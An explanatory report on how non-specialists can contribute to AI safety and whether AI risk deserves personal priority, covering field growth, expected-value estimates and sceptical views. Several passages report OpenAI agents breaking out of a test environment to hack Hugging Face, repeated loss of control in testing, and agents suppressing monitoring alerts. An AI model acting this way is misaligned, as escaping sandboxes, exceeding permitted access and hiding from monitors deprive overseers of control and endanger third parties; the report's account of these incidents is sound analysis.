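# Roles for non-specialists in AI safety, and whether to make AI risk a personal priority

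## What is AI safety work, and who does it?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes researching why AI systems behave as they do, testing them before and after release, protecting them against theft and misuse, and developing laws and company rules for how people build and use them. Some of the people who do this work are computer scientists, but many others draft legislation, run training courses, manage offices or fund projects. In this report, "non-specialist" means anyone who does not do technical AI safety research, including experts in other fields, such as tax lawyers and epidemiologists.

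AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". According to the report, the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. These groups can want different things. For example, a company may train a chatbot to refuse requests its users want it to grant. Alignment cannot be the whole of safety, because a perfectly obedient system is still dangerous if the person giving the orders wants to release a pathogen.

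"Risk" combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, and Bengio and colleagues apply the word to harms from AI-written scams to labour market upheaval. The argument about careers and donations is mostly about a narrower kind of AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Humans could lose control of the systems, someone could use them to kill large numbers of people, or a small group could use them to seize power. Experts disagree a good deal about how severe these dangers may become.

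A widely discussed case of misaligned behaviour came to light in the summer of 2026, involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated, without authorisation, to break out of their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning step by step, leaving an unusually full record. Safety workers told The Verge that they felt some vindication at having a real event to point to, and relief that none of the summer's incidents had done serious harm. Both reactions seem fair. The agents acted against their developer's intentions, which is what misalignment means, and they did so outside the laboratory. It is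 harder to say how much the episode implies about a catastrophe.

### How the field grew

People have worried about intelligent machines since the first computers, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces that worry from Alan Turing onwards. Paid work on the problem began much later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small American non-profit, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. There was little other paid work in that first decade, and even in 2015 the field probably had no more than a few dozen full-time researchers.

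Universities and companies took up safety work next. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley began work in 2016, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built safety teams, and Anthropic started in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The number of AI safety organisations began rising steeply around 2020.

Governments became involved in AI safety in 2023. That November, their representatives met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States each set up a public body to test advanced models. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. Companies also began to write frameworks describing what they would do as their models grew more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, though most of these commitments remain voluntary.

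The general public was the last group to get involved in AI safety, partly because the field preferred it that way. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the movement had mostly worked behind the scenes, which its members call an "inside game". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately excluded the public because researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach seemed to be the only audience that mattered. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI wanted the public involved. On 11 July 2026, demonstrators marched through San Francisco under the banner "Stop the AI Race". In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about*, Huo (2026) reports a similar complaint from AI researchers, who said that leading companies were racing to build more autonomous systems while safety fell behind.

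### How many people do it

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so their number has to be estimated. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the number at about 400, three quarters of them in technical work. The 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000.

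The most detailed count since then, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 at technical organisations and 500 at organisations that do policy research, governance or advocacy. A corresponding estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Much of the fivefold increase in non-technical work must come from counting more organisations, because the 2025 data imply non-technical growth of about 30% a year, which would turn 100 people into about 220 over three years.

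The total is uncertain for other reasons too. The person who compiled it looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One group appears in the technical list twice. The list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, although a member of its staff thinks perhaps a quarter of its work is relevant. The total probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes, since it misses many Chinese institutes and academics who do safety research without using the label. It also includes 25 people at OpenAI across technical and governance work, while other reports put the company's safety staff at roughly 200. The two figures are based on different definitions of a safety job.

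Other observers give only orders of magnitude. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment alone. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A reasonable estimate from all these sources is at least 1,100 people and at most a few thousand.

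It is even less clear how many of them are non-specialists. The 2025 count mostly classifies organisations, not jobs. It lists MATS, which trains researchers and pairs them with mentors, as a technical organisation with 20 staff, though running such a programme also takes recruiters and event managers. The figure of 500 therefore leaves out an unknown number of people who do no research, and it includes policy researchers, some of whom have technical training.

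### Work other than research

The author of 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, a writer named Avital, first assumed that the field wanted only technical talent and money, and went to graduate school for medieval history instead. The main kinds of work open to someone in that position are these:

- Operations and management staff handle hiring, payroll, contracts, offices and events, without which the researchers would have to do it themselves.
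- Communications workers explain the field's findings to people outside it, in articles, videos, social media posts and interviews.
- Grantmakers investigate projects and decide which ones a funder supports, and only a few dozen people in the world do this for AI safety.
- Policy staff analyse, draft and negotiate rules, whether they sit in a legislature, a government agency, a think tank or an AI company.
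- Field-builders bring people into AI safety and then train them, introduce them to one another or help them find jobs.
- Donors pay for all of this, in sums that run from a few dollars a month to the hundreds of millions a year that a handful of large funders provide.
- Political action covers voting, writing to representatives, giving to candidates and joining campaigns, and most of it fits around an ordinary job.

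Jobs in operations, management, recruiting, events and programmes are often called generalist roles. The categories overlap. Someone who runs a fellowship, for example, does both operations and field-building. *Field Building Projects*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, lists workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources as field-building.

People also move between roles. Jeffrey Ladish founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A couple of years later, he came to think that there was plenty of research on his topic and that the field now needed people to explain it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in a documentary trailer that has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. 80,000 Hours also mentions people who left technical jobs for communications,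 policy, field-building or operations because they thought they were needed more there. These are individual judgements, some of them relayed by 80,000 Hours, which exists to steer people into such careers, and they don't establish how often the move is right.

### Four ideas for comparing options

Discussions of whether to do any of this lean on a small vocabulary, most of it from economics.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a household has a 1-in-500 chance this year of a fire that would cost $200,000. Its expected loss is $400. A $30 smoke alarm that halves the expected loss is worth $200, so the household should buy it, even though the alarm will do nothing in nearly every year. The usual case for working on AI risk is similar, since the work would slightly reduce the probability of an enormous loss. But while insurers can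 look up how often houses burn, there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the expected value can vary widely depending on the probability someone assumes.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a volunteer packs 100 boxes in an evening at a food bank. If she had stayed at home, the next person on the waiting list would have packed 90, so she added 10 boxes, not 100. Her full effect also depends on what that other volunteer did with the free evening. By the same reasoning, taking a job makes less difference if there was a strong runner-up than if the post would have stayed empty.

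Neglectedness describes how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. Additional work on a neglected problem tends to achieve more because the easiest tasks have not yet been done. AI safety looks neglected by this measure. The Office for National Statistics estimates that Britain had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, while perhaps a few thousand people work on AI safety worldwide. The comparison is crude because green jobs can include work such as installing heat pumps, and nobody knows how many people should work on AI safety. Neglect is also not enough to make a problem worth working on, since a problem may attract few people because nothing they could do would help. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* therefore claims both that this work is neglected and that it is tractable, meaning that effort brings progress.

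Personal fit is how well someone would do in a role compared with other people who might fill it and with the other roles they could take. In a village putting on a musical, one resident might sing well but also be the only person who can wire a lighting desk. A dozen of her neighbours sing well too, so she does more for the show by working on the lighting, even if she is better known for singing. To find such strengths, 80,000 Hours suggests asking what people come to you for advice about, what managers or professors have called you unusually good at, and what most other people seem confusingly bad at.

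### What "high priority" can mean

People who call AI risk a high priority can have very different commitments in mind. The least demanding is attention, which means reading about the subject, following the news and knowing roughly what the arguments are. That may take an hour or two a week, and it is now common. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his post drew 159 million views. More senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which compares the post with a resignation message by Jan Leike of OpenAI that drew 6.1 million views in May 2024. View counts don't show how many people read a post or were persuaded by it, but far more people now give AI risk some attention than work on it.

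Voting and speaking out take more commitment. A citizen might weigh candidates' positions on AI, write to a representative or go on a march. This would take some evenings a year, and those evenings and that vote could have served other causes. Politicians do notice. Thompson writes that dozens of them, in the United States and elsewhere, called for new safety rules in the days around Coxon's resignation.

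Donations can range from a token gift to a fixed share of income. Members of Giving What We Can, a group of donors, pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income to charities they judge effective. Donating is a convenient form of commitment because donors can stop or redirect their gifts the next month. It also depends little on personal fit, since a dentist's thousand dollars buys as much as a programmer's.

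A career is the largest of the four. Working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years comes to 80,000 hours, which gives the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours its name. Changing careers can mean losing income, retraining or moving to another city, and it is hard to undo. Personal fit and counterfactual impact therefore matter far more for a career choice than for a vote or a donation.

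People often confuse the claim that AI risk deserves more of society's effort with the claim that a particular person should supply that effort. A nurse can believe that governments should spend ten times as much on AI safety, vote accordingly, and stay in nursing, just as most people who want a better fire service don't become firefighters. Conversely, an experienced event manager with an offer from a safety organisation might sensibly take the job while doubting that the field as a whole needs to grow.

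## Why would someone who is not a researcher put AI risk first?

Some people outside research conclude that they should supply the effort themselves, and they give AI risk the largest share of their career or their money. Most of them reason along similar lines, and 80,000 Hours has published the fullest version of the argument. Its premises are:

1. Advanced AI could do harm on the largest possible scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.
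2. The probability of such a catastrophe is not tiny.
3. More work on the problem makes the catastrophe less likely.
4. Few people do that work, so each additional person makes a larger difference than they would in a crowded field.
5. Much of the work needs no technical skill.
6. Therefore a non-specialist can do an unusual amount of good by working on AI risk.

Multiplying the size of the harm by its probability gives the expected loss. Even an enormous expected loss is a reason to change jobs only if the work would reduce it. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely but unavoidable might reasonably choose to spend more time with their family instead. The claim about small numbers also depends on the work being useful. The claim about skills further assumes that safety organisations are short of good non-technical staff as well as researchers. If they already have all the accountants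 they can use, one more adds little, however important the cause.

### The evidence behind the premises

Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, bases the case for large-scale harm on how AI could speed up progress. Progress has always been limited by how fast people could come up with ideas and put them into practice. AI that could do most valuable mental work would remove that limit, because its owners could make perhaps thousands, or even hundreds of millions, of copies. If the copies also did AI research, they could build better successors, and some researchers think a century of progress might then fit into a decade. Governments would have very little time to notice an AI system escaping control or a small group using one to take power. Qureshi adds that people who reject this whole account can still have reason to worry, since a much less capable system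 might help someone design a pathogen.

Qureshi cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Forecasters with strong track records have given much lower estimates.

The evidence that more work would help is thinner. Qureshi's main reason for optimism is that people choose to design and release these systems, so people can influence the outcome. Those with the most influence have poor incentives, because companies are competing for customers and politicians are thinking about the next election. They leave useful work undone that people with other motives could do. These arguments are plausible and suggest that somebody could change the outcome, but they don't establish how much another thousand people would change it.

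The claim that few people do this work is much easier to support. Qureshi points out that the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, which may be as many as work on the most important AI risks worldwide.

Qureshi also addresses the worry that it's foolish to build a career on something that may never happen. Qureshi replies that trying to do as much good as possible is different from making sure of doing some good, and that it means accepting some risk of achieving nothing. For such choices, Qureshi recommends using expected value, tempered by common sense. Qureshi concludes that a person who finds a role in AI risk that really suits them has a very good chance of having found their best option, but does not think every reader should "drop what they're doing".

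### 80,000 Hours takes its own advice

In 2025, 80,000 Hours applied the argument to its own work by announcing that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at almost all mental work. The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had also researched and promoted careers in other areas, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

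Staff at 80,000 Hours gave several reasons for putting AI risk first. They thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Lawmakers had not yet settled the rules for AGI, so early efforts might have a lasting effect. Few people were working on the risks, and 80,000 Hours was unusually well placed to direct more people to that work because it already helped people choose careers.

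New articles on subjects other than AI more or less stopped, but the old ones stayed online, and the job board still listed roles unrelated to AI, though with a higher bar. Staff decided what still qualified by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely a topic related to AI. Advice on biosecurity, for example, could qualify if AI was making pandemics more likely.

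80,000 Hours said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that people with different expectations about AI could reasonably disagree. Its decision would leave other causes more neglected, so it encouraged someone else to set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also repeated that not everyone who wants to do the most good with their career should work on AI.

One reader argued that the organisation should have launched the AI project under a new name and kept the old service running for every cause, because newer groups could not quickly replace the trust and high search ranking it had built over thirteen years. The reader also saw short timelines as a reason to keep supporting other causes. If AGI is five years off, the world needs its nuclear and pandemic specialists to do their best work during those five years, whether or not they care about AI. A staff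 member replied that the scarce resources were the existing website and team's time, and that a site covering everything equally would misrepresent how urgent the team believed AI to be.

The decision shows that the staff believe their argument enough to give something up for it, but it is not independent evidence that the argument is right, because the same people had been making the case. They are also in a different position from most of their readers. An organisation that already knows the field and has an audience of job-seekers can redirect its next thousand hours fairly easily, while a 45-year-old pharmacist, for example, has neither advantage and would be giving up much more.

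### "Almost anyone can help"

Benjamin Todd made a broader case in a May 2026 interview about his new book for 80,000 Hours. According to Qureshi, who interviewed him, Todd's core message is that there are many ways "almost anyone can help", with or without a technical background.

Todd thinks people too easily equate AI risk with alignment, and alignment with a puzzle for technical researchers. He compares the coming change to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with nobody knowing where it leads. A change like that would create problems that need people from many professions. Stopping a few people from using AI to seize power is mostly a matter of politics and institutions. Protection against engineered pandemics needs engineers and people who can build companies. If AI systems might be sentient, someone has to work out how the law should treat them. Todd still considers loss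 of control the most important and neglected danger, but he no longer thinks it is the only one worth a career.

The organisations working on these problems also need people to run them. 80,000 Hours has surveyed organisations it considers effective about which staff are hardest to find, and Todd reports that many named operations staff. He says communications and policy are short of people too.

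Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and most wanted to remain a philosopher. She instead went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved to AI policy and ended up leading the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. TIME has named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Todd argues that people often become interested in a subject once they are good at it, so a lack of passion for AI at the start needn't rule anyone out. That seems right, but we can tell little from one person's success about how many others tried the same thing and failed, and Todd warns that many of these jobs have a lot of applicants per place.

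He suggests that people who stay in their present job donate, talk to others about AI risk, and get involved in politics. He gives METR, a non-profit that measures how close AI is to automating AI research, as an example of where money could help. Its staff told him they had about 30 excellent projects but could take on only one or two in the next quarter. He thinks even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful. He also wants voters to build support for a pause of a year or two if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, because he doubts that companies would stop on their own. He expects that people who can change careers would achieve more by doing so than by any of these.

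The claim that almost anyone can help with AI safety is much easier to defend than the claim that a non-specialist can do unusual good. Correcting a false statement about AI on X helps, as does picking up litter, but to put AI risk first, a person needs some reason to think their time or money would do much more good there than elsewhere.

Todd urges people who already accept that comparison to be consistent. He has noticed that many who call AI the most pressing problem give their money to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thinks this makes sense only if money, relative to talent, is far less useful in AI than in global health, and he doubts the difference is that large. But a donor who gives to malaria nets because the evidence for them is better can reply that they never accepted the estimates that put AI first.

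### Whether the case needs future generations

Much of the early writing on AI risk came from longtermists, who think the long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now, often because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Some of them argue that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, might have its own goals but be harmless, or might do what people want, in which case it could multiply whatever they value, from health to knowledge, for as long as civilisation lasts. They conclude that because the likely outcomes are either extremely good or extremely bad, nobody who cares about the distant future can be neutral about AI, and nearly all such people should work on AI or on something that affects it. They include most biologists in this, and they count jobs such as executive assistant and novelist as ways of helping.

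Even this version exempts people who have personal reasons to do something else. Changing careers can require large sacrifices, and most people care about things besides their impact. Its supporters object when someone stays in another field because they like it, then deceives themselves into thinking it also does the most good.

Other longtermists think this goes too far, because a person ideally suited to preventing nuclear war might protect the future better by doing that. The longtermist version of the case also makes the stakes larger without strengthening the claims about useful work and useful skills.

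Nor does anyone need longtermism to think the stakes are high. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, prefers to tell non-philosophers that they and everyone they know might die, which asks them to accept no controversial theory. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, says that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within his lifetime would be reason enough to act, and that talk of future generations is a distraction. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "x-risk" is the risk of extinction or something equally final.)

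The most careful version of the argument based on people alive today is *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), by Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley. They think the longtermist argument is a poor basis for public policy because many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. They add that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices now for minuscule reductions in risk. So they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

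They begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, that comes to about 1.85% per decade. Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

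The next step is to put a dollar value on reducing the risk. Agencies look at what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their chance of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. That sum is called the "value of a statistical life", and it was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. Shulman and Thornley use the department's lowest figure, $7 million, to be cautious.

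They then propose measures costing under $400 billion over a decade, which they judge would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. After a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is still $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

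The arithmetic is sound, but its most important number, the 0.1 percentage points, is a judgement. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar. Many people will agree, but anyone who doesn't has little to check the number against.

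The package also has little to do with AI. They itemise about $320 billion of spending, most of it on biodefence and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so we can't conclude from their total that the AI spending in particular is worthwhile. But on their cautious figures, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

### The self-interested version

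Shulman and Thornley say that "even entirely self-interested Americans" should hope for more government spending on these risks. The package would cost about $1,200 per American and, on cautious estimates, give each of them extra safety worth almost $2,000.

The same voter has no comparable reason to change careers. Suppose someone's work on AI safety cuts everyone's chance of dying by one in a million. At $11.8 million per statistical life, the extra safety is worth about $12 to the worker and nearly $4 billion to Americans as a whole, but they don't pay the worker for it. Clean air and national defence pose the same problem. Each person benefits when everyone contributes but does better still if only the others do, which is why governments pay for such things out of taxes.

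So self-interest is a reason for society to do more about AI risk, but it gives a particular person almost no reason to do more. Someone can have other selfish reasons, such as a good salary or interesting colleagues. Todd says that "even on a selfish level" he feels a bit less stressed when he is doing his part. That may matter a great deal to him, but it depends on temperament, and working on a frightening subject all day could easily make someone more stressed.

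Concern for other people leads a person from voting with AI risk in mind to making it a career, and that concern can be mostly for people alive today.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Another 1,000 people join the field, and over their careers they cut that risk by a hundredth of itself, from 10% to 9.9%. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, so each of the workers accounts for one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that gives

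8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives per worker.

If one of them had instead kept a better-paid job and given $10,000 a year to global health charities for forty years, the $400,000 would have saved 80 lives at $5,000 per life. Working on AI risk comes out 100 times better in this calculation, even without counting future people.

The $5,000 is a fair round number for the cost of saving a life. GiveWell is an American non-profit that studies how much good charities do per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the money to save 86,000 lives, which is just under $5,000 each, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

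These figures are not precise either. GiveWell describes its own estimates as "extremely rough", and it has lowered the minimum standard a grant must meet, from eight times its benchmark in 2025 to six times in May 2026, so an extra dollar may now buy somewhat less. Costs vary from place to place as well. For vitamin A, GiveWell puts the range at $1,000 to $8,500 per life, and at those two extremes the $400,000 would save 400 lives or 47. But behind that range stand 11 large randomised trials, and nothing similar exists for the worker's side of the comparison, where small changes to the assumptions produce very different answers:

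| Risk of catastrophe | Share of the risk that 1,000 extra workers remove | Chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job | Expected lives per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 100% | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 100% | 800 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 80 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 24 |

If the inputs together are 100 times too generous, working and giving each save 80 lives. If they are any more generous than that, giving saves more. Several smaller errors can combine to produce this result, such as overestimating the risk tenfold, overestimating the effect of the work tenfold, and being a little too confident that the job would otherwise have gone to someone worse.

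The example treats all 1,000 workers alike, but a non-specialist such as an events manager lowers the risk mainly by helping other people do so. A good events manager might make ten researchers noticeably more productive and deserve more credit than any of them, or the researchers might have managed without one. If the events manager has a tenth of the average worker's effect, the estimate falls from 8,000 lives to 800, even if the other inputs are right.

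Averages can also overstate what one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an earlier attempt at this sort of calculation, noted that it divided the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. But 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. The example avoids part of this error by counting only the effect of the extra workers, but the first of the 1,000 would still do more than the last.

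Malaria charities may also be the wrong comparison, because someone who accepts the premises could give the $400,000 to AI safety instead. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, the donation would fund four years of work, a tenth of a forty-year career, and save about 800 lives in expectation on the original assumptions. The donor would do a tenth as much good as the worker, so someone who could give $4 million would do as much good by keeping their current job and donating.

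The least known input is how much additional safety work lowers the risk. Surveys and forecasts can inform estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), an undergraduate's attempt at the calculation, reports finding no measurements of the effect of safety work. It instead assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5% of its previous level, a figure taken from a comment on an internet forum. The student later corrected errors in two other sources and warned that more of the figures might be wrong, so the totals are best ignored, but anyone who attempts this calculation faces the same lack of evidence.

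The result depends heavily on how much of the risk each doubling of the field is assumed to remove. Suppose the risk is again 10% and a field of 2,000 people grows to 3,000, a bit more than half a doubling. If a doubling removes 5% of the risk, each newcomer saves about 23,000 expected lives. A sceptic could assume 0.05% with as much evidence, which gives about 230. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) has an even wider range, though several of its assumptions change at once. On its low assumptions, a year of work saves about one life, slightly fewer than its estimate of 1.2 for a £3,000 donation. On its middle assumptions, saving a life takes five minutes of work.

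All of these calculations also assume that safety work does some good, but readers of the student's essay pointed out that it might do harm. One believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If a given job would have that effect, the high stakes become a reason not to take it. The same reader advised that nobody should start a career in AI safety until they can explain how earlier work did damage and how they would avoid repeating it.

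## Is the risk likely enough, and can one person change it enough?

The calculation of lives saved per worker assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe and gave each newcomer a one-in-a-million share in preventing it. Critics dispute both numbers. Some think the risk is much smaller, or decades away. Others accept the risk but doubt that anyone should reorganize their life around such a small chance of making a difference, or that we can tell which actions help. People also disagree about how much the future is worth, and some think it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe, which contradicts the view that the risk is small.

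### The risk may be low, or slow to arrive

The fullest argument for staying calm about AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change the world about as fast as those did, over decades, with people in control throughout.

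Their argument about speed distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and institutions learning to use those products. A laboratory breakthrough has little effect until the later steps follow. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes on the road was too dangerous. If AI spreads that slowly, companies and governments will have time to notice harms and correct them.

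The argument about control relies partly on commercial incentives. A business won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that tries to steal paperclips from a shop because its owner told it to fetch them as quickly as possible. The owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

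Narayanan and Kapoor stop short of concluding, as some people do, that the market will make AI safe by default. They note that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners on safety until regulators made them pay for the damage. Social media companies have mostly escaped paying, partly because it is hard to prove what harm their products cause. Their essay also leaves out military AI.

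Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero and that research could help us find out. Similarly, when astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, they kept tracking it because they were unsure, and better measurements later settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust anyone's percentage for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the 10% in the worked example, but not to replace it with zero.

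The two authors have since refined their view. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. In a September post, he said that full self-improvement is where people could lose control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. He still doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He points out that companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need engineers, and that it is unclear how much better off their users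 are.

So much depends on how close self-improvement is. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. Clark has an interest in the subject as a co-founder of Anthropic, but he argues mainly from public test results. He cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. He also cites a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster eleven months later.

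AI systems did less well at fine-tuning small language models. The models they tuned scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for those tuned by human experts. In May Clark also doubted that AI could come up with radically new ideas, but he thought it might not need them, because most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

A later estimate bears on Narayanan's doubt that automating tasks speeds up progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic at the company's request and found that a year's improvement in benchmark scores would previously have taken two years. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though a doubled pace is still far short of an explosion.

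Plenty of informed people don't expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates two claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon, one about where AI is heading and the other about how fast and how far it will go. The evidence from 2026 supports the first much better than the second.

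The evidence of misbehaviour is harder to fit into the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger to come mainly from deployment, after a system has earned people's trust, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. This does not seem to have been a single lapse. The state of California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards. If every major lab has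 this problem, commercial pressure has not yet solved it.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can fairly answer that OpenAI disclosed the hack, nobody suffered serious harm, and a state sued the company, which is how institutions ought to respond to a dangerous product. But the state sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the incident. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast AI systems improve.

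### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gives much later dates than Clark's, though for a more demanding milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

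These dates don't strictly contradict Clark's, because an AI system could automate AI research and still be mediocre at giving tax advice. But anyone who accepts both has to explain why an AI that can build better AI would then take twenty years to master the other professions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the world outside AI research changes slowly.

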